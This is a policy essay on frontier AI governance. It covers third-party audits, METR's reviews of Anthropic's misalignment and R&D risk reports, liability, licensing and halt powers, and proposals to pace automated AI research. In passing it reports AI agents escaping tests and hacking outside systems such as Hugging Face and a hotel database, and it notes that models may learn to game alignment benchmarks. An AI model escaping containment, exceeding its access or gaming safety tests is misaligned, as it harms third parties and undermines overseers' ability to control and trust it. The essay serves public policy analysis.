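
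A dispute about Anthropic shows a difficulty with auditing companies against their own policies. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complained that the company had added a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its older safety policy, and that the new framework had no binding provisions on internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If Calvin is right, an auditor who checked Anthropic against the newer document could give it a clean report on internal use after checking very little.

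Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, makes a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She thinks talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". Developers don't make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark (a test of whether a model behaves as intended) may only show that training taught the model to do well on such benchmarks.

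This is a strong objection to certifying that a company's models are safe, but a weaker one to auditing plain facts. An auditor can already establish whether a company had its filters on, ran the tests it promised and kept proper logs. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures instead of only confirming the company's. That would help against lax policies, but until the science improves, two competent auditors could reach opposite verdicts on the same company.

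### A survey of 27 safety measures

Outside audits did well in the largest comparison of safety measures done before the state laws. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), 76 experts rated 27 measures that developers could take. The researchers picked people with recognised work in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, or chemical, biological and nuclear risks. About 40% came from universities, another 40% from non-profits, and only six people (7.9%) from industry.

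The experts rated their agreement that each measure would reduce each of four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and bias. They could also mark a measure as technically infeasible, but very few did. They also chose the ten measures they would combine. The table gives the lowest and highest agreement across the four risks for some of the leading measures, along with each measure's status in American state law two years later.

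| Measure | Experts who agreed it would work | State law by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and sharing of security information | 70–91% | Incident reports required in California, and from January 2027 in New York, but only for a narrow set of incidents |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | Required in California for large developers, which choose the methods |
| Outside audit of a model before release | 62–87% | Not required; Illinois will require annual audits of companies from 2028 |
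| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% | Partial, in California and Illinois |
| Risk limits set by an outside party that trigger a halt | 51–78% | Not required; developers set their own thresholds |

Uuk and colleagues attribute the success of the first three measures to the experts' preference for outside scrutiny, early evaluation and transparency. The study's ranking method probably helped too. A measure had to look useful against all four risks to come near the top, and incident reports can cover any of them. By contrast, filtering a model's inputs and outputs scored as high as 84% for one risk but only 51% for another.

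The survey measured expert opinion, and the experts were to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators oversaw it. An incident-reporting law that arguably doesn't cover the attack on Hugging Face falls far short of what they were rating. The survey also used "audit" to mean an outside judgement on a model's safety before release, which is closer to a test than to the company-wide audit that Brundage and colleagues describe.

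### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, presents a risk case for the company's models as of 15 July. The Next Web reported that Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, as "low", up from "very low" in February.

The argument is a chain of eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly. The third is that the models are very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout their behaviour without anyone knowing. For this third claim, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately used bad training processes, and an assessment of the current models. The fifth claim is that safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder kinds of misalignment. Anthropic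 also had its model Claude review the argument, but that is not really an outside check.

METR replied in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any passage, but did neither. METR says it made some small edits during the company's checks but changed no conclusions.

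Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the alignment training or the safeguards. That reassurance won't last long, since each new model is more capable than the last.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. They also saw examples that the company had withheld from the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good argument for showing outsiders confidential material.

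METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had already found that Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates AI research. The reviewers doubted the report's survey evidence and pointed out that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it fully.

Anthropic has since given METR much more access. Six METR researchers now have company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can't veto publication and can demand cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified.

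The first results of a high-access assessment came out in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. This disagreement was much more specific than any in the October review.

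However, the public can't check it very well. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could speed up other developers. METR describes the company's right to cut as covering "any non-public information", which sounds much broader than the narrow categories in the October announcement. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The reviewers had seen little in October, though they could publish all of it. A few weeks later they saw a lot, but readers had to take much of it on trust, and how reasonable that is depends on who the auditor is.

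### Who accredits and pays the auditor

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), published just before the new access began, newsletter writer SE Gyges argues that METR has too few people (about 35, against thousands at Anthropic), that its staff have close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. METR acknowledges the social ties. It takes no payment for its assessments, but companies give it free use of their models, which Gyges says is worth a lot of money.

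Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR can't be a meaningful check at all. METR called its host's report "far from adequate", which an evaluator that was only there for show would be unlikely to do. The point about authority is much harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the officials whom bank regulators place inside banks, but a bank, unlike an AI developer, can't remove those officials.

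Legislators have started to give auditors a legal footing. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). California's SB 53 requires no audit, because legislators dropped that clause before passing it. In September 2026, however, Governor Newsom signed two acts that mainly concern who may do the auditing:

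- SB 813 tells the state's Government Operations Agency to designate and regulate "independent verification organizations", which must have the expertise and methods to evaluate AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria.
- AB 1405 tells the same agency to create a register of AI auditors, who are to be objective and independent of the companies they assess.

Developers in Illinois may therefore be looking for auditors before California has designated any. Few firms are qualified, so the first audits could easily become a formality.

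In California a state agency will decide who qualifies as an auditor. Brundage and colleagues prefer a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of American listed companies. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A separate body could probably hire specialists and update its standards faster than a state agency, but companies might find it easier to influence.

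How to pay auditors is harder to settle. A company usually hires and pays its own financial auditor, and an auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial ties, standardise contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient firm, and require a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. They also call for other ways of paying auditors, and one possibility is a levy. New York's act already charges large developers a share of the regulator's costs, and a state could use a similar fund to choose and pay the auditor itself. Relying on donors, as METR does, avoids client fees but makes the auditor dependent on its donors.

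### Liability after harm

A legislature can also let developers make their own choices but require them to pay for the harm they cause. Under negligence, the ordinary rule for accidents, the injured party has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Strict liability removes the need to show a lack of care, so the injured party has to prove only that the developer's product or activity caused the harm.

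In the earlier example, an AI agent broke into a hotel chain's booking database. If the chain sued for negligence, its lawyers would have to explain what a reasonable developer would have done to contain the agent. Most of the evidence would be in the developer's files, and a court would have few settled standards for judging the developer's conduct. Under strict liability, the lawyers would mainly have to prove that the agent broke into the database.

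The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). If a court didn't also require proof of carelessness, the hotel would have a fairly easy case. The case would be harder if a criminal had used the model to attack the hotel on purpose, because the attack might not count as "unintended".

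Supporters of strict liability argue that it works without the government knowing which safeguards are effective, because the developer has the best information and a financial reason to use it. Opponents reply that a developer would also pay for accidents that no reasonable precaution could have prevented, and might hold back useful models as a result. Causation can also be hard to prove when one company trained the model, another modified it and a third gave it access to the internet.

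### How a shield changes a developer's incentives

Some proposals would combine audits with liability by protecting audited companies from lawsuits. A 2025 draft of SB 813 would have given developers certified by a private body a defence against claims for injury and property damage. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors" that would instead protect auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith.

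Suppose a developer's model has a 3% chance each year of causing $2 billion of damage, and a safeguard costing $20 million a year would cut that chance to 1%. Expected damage would fall by $40 million a year, from $60 million to $20 million, so the safeguard is worth buying. Suppose also that an audit costs $2 million, and that courts in negligence cases would treat the safeguard as reasonable care. The developer's expected yearly costs are as follows.

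| Rule | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Cheaper for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $20 million | Skip it |
| Negligence | $60 million | $20 million | Buy it |
| Strict liability | $60 million | $40 million | Buy it |
| Negligence, with a full shield after an audit that ignores the safeguard | $2 million | $22 million | Skip it |
| Negligence, with a full shield only if the auditor confirms the safeguard | $60 million | $22 million | Buy it |

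The shield preserves the incentive in the last row, where the audit standard is good, but removes it in the row above. There is no agreed standard for AI audits, so the bad case is a serious possibility. A shield also makes it more tempting to seek a lenient auditor. In this example, an auditor who didn't ask about the safeguard would save the developer $20 million a year compared with one who did, ten times the audit fee.

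A weaker shield would let the injured party defeat the defence by proving that the developer was careless despite its certificate. If this succeeded half the time against a developer without the safeguard, skipping the safeguard would cost the developer $32 million a year ($2 million for the audit and half of $60 million), so it would buy the safeguard. It would still have a financial reason to do so as long as the injured party's chance of success was above one in three. The weaker shield seems much safer while audits are new, although it would give companies less certainty.

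Liability also fails if the damage exceeds the company's assets. A start-up with $500 million in assets can't pay $2 billion in damages. Its expected loss without the safeguard is only 3% of $500 million, or $15 million a year, which is less than the safeguard costs, so neither negligence nor strict liability would give it a financial reason to buy the safeguard. Compulsory insurance for the full amount could fix this. Under strict liability, an insurer would charge at least $60 million a year without the safeguard and about $20 million with it. But the insurer would first need an auditor to check whether the safeguard worked.

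## Government powers to approve, delay or stop a model

Some expert reports recommend giving the state part of the decision over whether to release a model. Audits and liability leave that decision with the developer, although an audit may reveal that a model is dangerous and a court may later make the developer pay for the damage. The proposed powers range from keeping a register of developers to ordering a company to switch a model off.

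### Seven powers, from weakest to strongest

| Power | What triggers it | Who decides | On what evidence | What a developer can challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Passing a size or compute threshold | Nobody; the company files a form | Ownership and contact details | Whether the threshold applies |
| Notice before a training run | A planned run above a compute threshold | Nobody; the company sends a notice | The company's plans | Whether the threshold applies |
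| Compulsory access for testing | A new model, or a suspicion about an old one | A regulator or testing institute | The model itself | The scope of the demand |
| Evaluators inside the company | Being a covered developer | A regulator, which chooses the evaluators | Internal records and unreleased models | What the evaluators may see and publish |
| Approval before release | A request to release a model | A regulator or minister | Test results and planned safeguards | A refusal, or the conditions attached |
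| Approval before training | A request to start a run | A regulator or minister | Predicted abilities, security and test plans | A refusal, or the conditions attached |
| Order to halt or withdraw | Signs of danger at any time | A minister or regulator | Whatever is available, which may be little | The order, usually after it takes effect |

Some governments have already adopted the two weakest powers, registration and notification. New York will register large developers, and President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations until President Trump revoked it.

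In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes strengthening notification requirements in stages. Developers would first tell the government about a planned training run, then submit a risk assessment, and perhaps eventually wait for permission, as companies already do for rocket launches. The developer would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. The regulator would have to judge predictions about the model, since it couldn't be tested before it was trained.

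A company could also train a model in secret. Belfield suggests that auditors of large data centres receive anonymised usage reports, or send cryptographic challenges to random chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so the developer's work stays confidential.

A halt order comes last because it can remove a model that thousands of businesses rely on. In another sense, approval is the stronger power, because it affects every covered model and requires the developer to justify release rather than requiring an official to justify a halt.

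In Britain and the US, companies can usually ask a court to review an official's decision, but judges tend to check whether the official followed the law rather than reassess the technical judgement. A case can also take longer than a model stays competitive. Developers would probably benefit more from a deadline, such as a rule letting them release a model if the regulator hasn't answered within 30 days. But an understaffed regulator would then approve models by default.

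### Two cases that need different powers

Most debate about licensing concerns approval before release. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the incidents of summer 2026 happened earlier, while companies were developing and testing models that the public couldn't use. Nobody had yet asked to release those models, so a release licence would have come too late.

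The attack on Hugging Face in July is a good example. Under registration and notice rules, officials would have been informed that OpenAI was training a large model, which they already knew. Government testers with access to the model might have found that it was good at hacking, but OpenAI's mistakes were in how it set up the test. An evaluator working inside the company could have noticed those mistakes. A halt order might have shortened the attack if officials had heard about it in time.

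If a developer is about to publish a dangerous model's weights, an evaluator inside the company can warn the government but can't stop the release. A halt order issued after publication binds the developer but doesn't affect copies that others have already downloaded. The state therefore has to require approval for release or order a halt before the weights are published. This only works on developers within the state's reach. The British Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that Chinese developers are producing more and more open-weight models, which are easy to adopt and hard to control. Britain could forbid its banks and hospitals to use such a model, but could do little about a criminal who had downloaded it.

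### *Guardrails for growth*

The committee's report, published on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in British arrangements and recommends action on each. Five of them mainly concern state power:

| Gap | Power needed to fill it |
|---|---|
| No statutory access to models | Compulsory access for testing |
| Weak controls on internal use, training and containment | Authority over a developer before release |
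| No evidence of safety before release | A duty to produce the evidence, and perhaps an official who can reject it |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Halt orders |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | A stricter check before a developer publishes weights |

The other gaps are undefined limits on acceptable harm, unverified safety claims, no mandatory incident reporting, inadequate liability, and poor whistleblower protection. The undefined limits affect every power in the table, because an official can't fairly refuse a model as too risky until somebody has decided how much risk is acceptable. The committee wants the government to set those limits and answer to Parliament for them.

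The AI Security Institute currently tests models with the developers' consent. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praises its work but warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

The committee also describes five approaches that may all be necessary: laws against known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The general duty would cover dangers nobody had thought to list, but developers might learn what it required only when a regulator or court told them. Specific rules are clearer but go out of date sooner, so there is good reason to have both specific rules and a general duty.

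Ministers have moved towards the committee's position without accepting it. In February 2026 Kanishka Narayan, now the minister for AI, told Parliament that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Under that approach a medical regulator oversees a hospital's AI, but nobody oversees the laboratory that trains the model. After the summer's incidents, Narayan told MPs that agents had taken consequential actions their operators never intended (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026).

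Narayan was still reluctant to legislate, saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*). At the Labour Party conference in September, he argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence because it lacks the necessary data centres and its copyright law makes training a frontier language model illegal. This argument is a weak answer to the committee, which is mostly worried about models from abroad.

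In October the British government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would cover foreign developers. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and make them run tests, with sanctions for those that refuse. A developer could come within the bill's scope as a critical supplier if an energy company used its model. Smith's main complaint is that ministers introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments. The complaint is fair, because a power this broad would normally get its own bill.

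On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced four principles, according to a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* from the committee's chair, Byrne (2026). They are human control at every level, openness from developers, independent verification and the use of AI for good. The verifiers might work inside the companies. Burnham also quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute, which believed, with much uncertainty, that capabilities could outpace "the ability to oversee and control them". The principles create no legal powers and are a starting point for talks during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

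### Three bills in Congress

American legislators have proposed going further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
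| Lead sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Power to block, without binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, and a Commerce Secretary who can block release |
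| Applies to internal use | Not through a federal standard | Not through its release approval | Yes, with testing before internal deployment |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The difference between blocking and approving matters most when the regulator is slow. If it had ten staff and twenty models to examine, developers would have to wait under MONITOR, while under FRONTIER they could release models that nobody in government had looked at.

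Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance group Fathom, supports FRONTIER's use of independent verifiers. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he argues that fixed rules can't keep up with the technology but that a competitive market of verifiers could. Competition might equally reward the most lenient verifier, which is already a problem in auditing.

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three. It would also let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. Its testing before internal deployment is the closest match to the summer's incidents, though a company might argue that a hacking test is not deployment. Its main weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, so if Congress passed it in April 2027, they would begin in October 2028. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately, but would have few evaluators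 to advise on when to use them during those 18 months.

SAFE has one Republican backer, Maloy, and the revised FRONTIER Act has lost the formal support of Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original. In September, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's bill or two other Senate proposals.

### Federal override of state laws

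For most of the past two years, the fight in Washington was over whether a federal law should preempt, or replace, state AI laws. In June 2025, a Senate committee tried to give states broadband money only if they accepted a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That December, President Trump ordered White House advisers to work with Congress on a law that would preempt state AI laws, according to Morrison Foerster (2025).

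The next attempt was the Great American AI Act, a draft of almost 300 pages from Obernolte and Trahan. It would have left general laws and companion chatbot rules in place but could have displaced the three states' frontier laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal safety framework yet proposed but thought its preemption made it harmful overall. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI also objected, telling ArcaMax that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

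Obernolte and Trahan then wrote a narrower bill, the original FRONTIER Act of July 2026. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it let the government suspend a model's development or deployment and overrode new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. By December, none of the three main bills overrode stronger state laws.

Supporters of preemption want to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) takes this reason from the sponsors' own summary. This argument for a single federal rule gets stronger as the government's powers over a model increase. It is fairly weak for disclosure, because the three state laws share their thresholds and a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day deadline. A patchwork would be a serious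 problem for approvals, because a developer that needed permission from several states would have to wait for the slowest one.

### Licensing without a licensing law

The US government has already used some of the strongest powers in the table without a statute written for AI. Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which officials would see top models up to 30 days before release, and set up a clearinghouse for sharing software vulnerabilities. The legal website Just Security notes that the order does not create mandatory licensing, which the administration could not lawfully have imposed without authority from an existing or new statute.

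On 12 June the Commerce Department used an existing export control statute to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The Brennan Center (2026) describes a "chaotic" ban on use by foreigners. An online service can't easily tell foreign users from American ones, which may be why Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone. It restored them on 1 July. The federal government also vetted the "trusted partners" who first received OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

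The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In early November 2026 it was still refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only", and Lawfare reaches a similar conclusion about the system as a whole. By early December a White House body called the SI Force had also given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

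Outsiders can't tell what evidence triggers a restriction, or what a developer must show to have it lifted. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based" in remarks quoted by PYMNTS. Appeals are also limited, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions under it from the usual court review of agency action. A company can still appeal within the Commerce Department or try to persuade a judge that officials exceeded their powers.

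To its credit, the administration acted within days on models with serious cyber capabilities. Officials could have acted as quickly under published criteria if they had prepared them in advance. MONITOR would turn the present practice into law, which would at least give developers written rules to consult.

### The EU's powers

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can inspect them, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which is hundreds of times the maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53.

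Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from a provider. If these are not enough, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then ask the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model, and can fine a provider that doesn't comply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. This procedure is much clearer than the American one, but providers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

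Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had escaped from tests and hacked outside systems. Some lawyers think the act's research exemption covers the escapes, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026). If they are right, EU law has the same gap that MacCarthy and Beier identified in release licensing.

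### The case for prior approval, premise by premise

The case for requiring approval before release depends on serious harm beginning after release, as it would if a criminal used a public model to attack a bank or a terrorist downloaded one. In the summer's incidents, the harm began before release, so approval alone is not enough.

They also assume that tests can separate dangerous models from safe ones. The tests don't have to be perfect to be useful. Suppose one model in 20 is dangerous, and a regulator's tests catch 80% of the dangerous models but wrongly flag 10% of the safe ones. Out of 100 models, the regulator blocks four of the five dangerous ones and between nine and ten safe ones, so about 70% of the models it blocks are safe. Leaving aside the harm from making every developer wait, blocking the flagged models is still worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does more than about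 2.4 times as much harm as blocking a safe one, which seems likely where a catastrophe is possible.

Nobody knows the real error rates, and a regulator would be slow to learn them because, with five models a year, a dangerous one would turn up about once in four years. Developers also update models after approval, so the regulator would have to decide which changes need a new test.

The power to approve, delay or stop a model is useful only if the regulator makes better decisions than the developer would. A developer gains all the revenue from an early release and bears only part of the harm, so it has a reason to take too much risk. Regulators have the opposite bias, since the public blames them if a model they approved causes a disaster but hardly notices when they delay a useful one. Which bias is worse depends on how bad the disaster could be.

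The last premise is that an order to stop a model after release would come too late. This is plainly true once the weights are published. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the company can switch it off within minutes of an order, though an attack or a leaked weapon design may already have caused harm. The argument for prior approval is therefore strong for open-weight release of very capable models and noticeably weaker for models that stay on the developer's servers, where compulsory testing and a government power to halt the model would give much of the protection with less delay.

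### Objections to licensing

*Regulators lack expertise.* Khan said the administration had done no preparatory work and had not hired the experts it needed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says a release requirement would be only as strong as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, to keep pace with new models.

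Britain's institute shows that a government can hire skilled model testers, although one of the institute's tests went wrong in July. The Institute for Security and Technology says that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The objection is therefore a good reason to build a testing body before giving it a veto, but not to withhold the veto permanently.

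One objection to licences is that they protect incumbents. In 2024, a House of Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which the largest companies shape the rules to suit themselves, SCL reported. OpenAI had called for licences for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Belfield replies that a compute threshold would exempt small companies and that compliance would cost a small fraction of a frontier model's budget.

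This argument is convincing about paperwork but less convincing about delay. A company with a popular product can wait three months for approval more easily than a challenger that needs revenue from its first big model. A short approval deadline that applied equally to every company would help the challenger.

*Rivals abroad gain.* Stratfor argues that the American restrictions could slow innovation at home and help Chinese companies sell competing models overseas. A 30-day review would use up about a sixth of a developer's six-month lead. The delays need not add up, because researchers can work on the next model while officials test the last one. They would add up if the company also had to wait before using the model internally, as SAFE would require, so the objection is stronger against SAFE. A licence requirement would also apply to foreign companies that want to sell in the US, so they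 would gain mainly in other countries.

Countries outside the US may get models late, or not at all, because of regulation or American controls. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Smith attributes this to regulatory friction. After the restrictions of 2026, the Commons science committee warned that American controls could also cut off Britain's access, according to MLex.

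The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, adds that whoever holds office will eventually use the power to block models for political ends. It prefers voluntary testing by CAISI, with developers sharing new models a few weeks before release. In June, officials restricted models under unpublished criteria, which supports the institute's worry about political use. But the developers were already cooperating with CAISI voluntarily, and the government still used export controls. Published criteria and written reasons for each refusal, which a court could examine, would do more to limit abuse than voluntary testing.

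### An industry-run regulator

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body as a compromise on 14 July 2026. It would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers fund and which regulates them under the supervision of a federal agency. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for selling in the US. Three days after the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

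Such a body could pay salaries that attract people from the companies, which partly answers the objection about expertise. But its funding is also its biggest weakness. The Council on Foreign Relations compares the arrangement with credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers whose securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA requires public governors to outnumber industry ones, but critics worry that the public governors can come to favour the industry over time.

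Secrecy would be harder to maintain than in finance because unreleased models, unlike a broker's accounts, are national security assets. A body that held every company's unreleased models would be a prime target for spies. Foreign governments might also hesitate to accept the verdicts of an organisation that American companies fund.

The Council on Foreign Relations proposes dividing the work into three parts. Only neutral funders would pay for writing the safety standards, companies would pay for shared testing tools, and evaluation would be separate from both. This division seems sensible, but evaluators would still need guaranteed access to models, which each company now grants one release at a time under a nondisclosure agreement. They would also need a way to handle disputes with developers that reject their findings. A broker can appeal a FINRA penalty to the Securities and Exchange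 Commission and then to a federal court. An AI standards body would likewise need a public agency behind it, and Congress would probably have to give that agency its powers first.

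## Slowing development and agreements between governments

A regulator that judges models one at a time cannot control how quickly new ones appear. If AI does most of the research needed to build better AI, new models could appear faster than anyone can test them. Some developers and legislators therefore want to control the speed of development or ban certain systems. Their proposals differ greatly, though news reports often treat them as the same.

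| Proposal | What it measures | What it forbids | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the ability to slow down | How much AI research AI does, and how companies use their chips | Nothing for now | The employees' letter of July 2026 |
| Slowing down | Time since training, or a model's capability | The next step, until time has passed or safeguards are ready | Dario Amodei's waiting period |
| Banning a class of system | Whether a system has certain abilities | Building the system at all | The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |

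A person can support the first and oppose the other two.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into other companies, employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) puts the total above 1,200 a day later, and Willison (2026) gives 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

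The open letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In its statement of support, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI says only that AI development may one day speed up so much that the world will need to pace it.

They probably turned to government because no company can solve the problem alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that slows down alone falls behind, so each keeps going whatever the others do.

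### Three claims behind the letter

The Institute for Progress, or IFP, an American think tank, breaks the case for the letter into three claims:

1. Frontier AI companies are close to fully automating AI research and development.
2. Automating it would pose serious risks.
3. Building the option to "pace" is a good way to address those risks.

IFP finds real but uncertain support for the first claim. The length of software task that models can complete had been doubling about every seven months. In one open-ended safety project, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. Two people is a very small comparison group, and Anthropic was testing its own product. IFP also noted that, as of August, benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up in overall progress.

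Newer evidence is stronger. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), METR estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) that METR also found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. This speedup is still far short of AI doing the research without people.

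The second claim rests more on argument than on measurement. IFP names three risks that it considers plausible but hard to evaluate. New attack methods could arrive before defences, especially in biology. Models could improve faster than a company's ability to monitor them. A company could also keep far better models for itself than it sells, which would give it great economic or political power. The attack on Hugging Face supports the second risk, and IFP admits that the third is speculative.

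IFP says the third claim depends on what "pacing" means, since the letter's term is vague enough to cover almost any policy. Under the definition it suggests, experts would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety research, defences or products for customers. A "paced" industry might still improve much faster than today's. The definition seems sensible, but it leaves the hardest part, setting the thresholds, to others.

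Nearly all of IFP's 23 recommendations concern preparation. The most relevant are these:

- Congress should give CAISI, the government's testing body, at least $84 million a year.
- CAISI should write guidelines that say in advance what happens if capabilities grow extremely fast.
- Government and industry should set up a consortium to develop ways of checking how a data centre uses its chips, and build one fully verifiable data centre.
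- Intelligence agencies should find out where foreign competitors keep large amounts of computing power.
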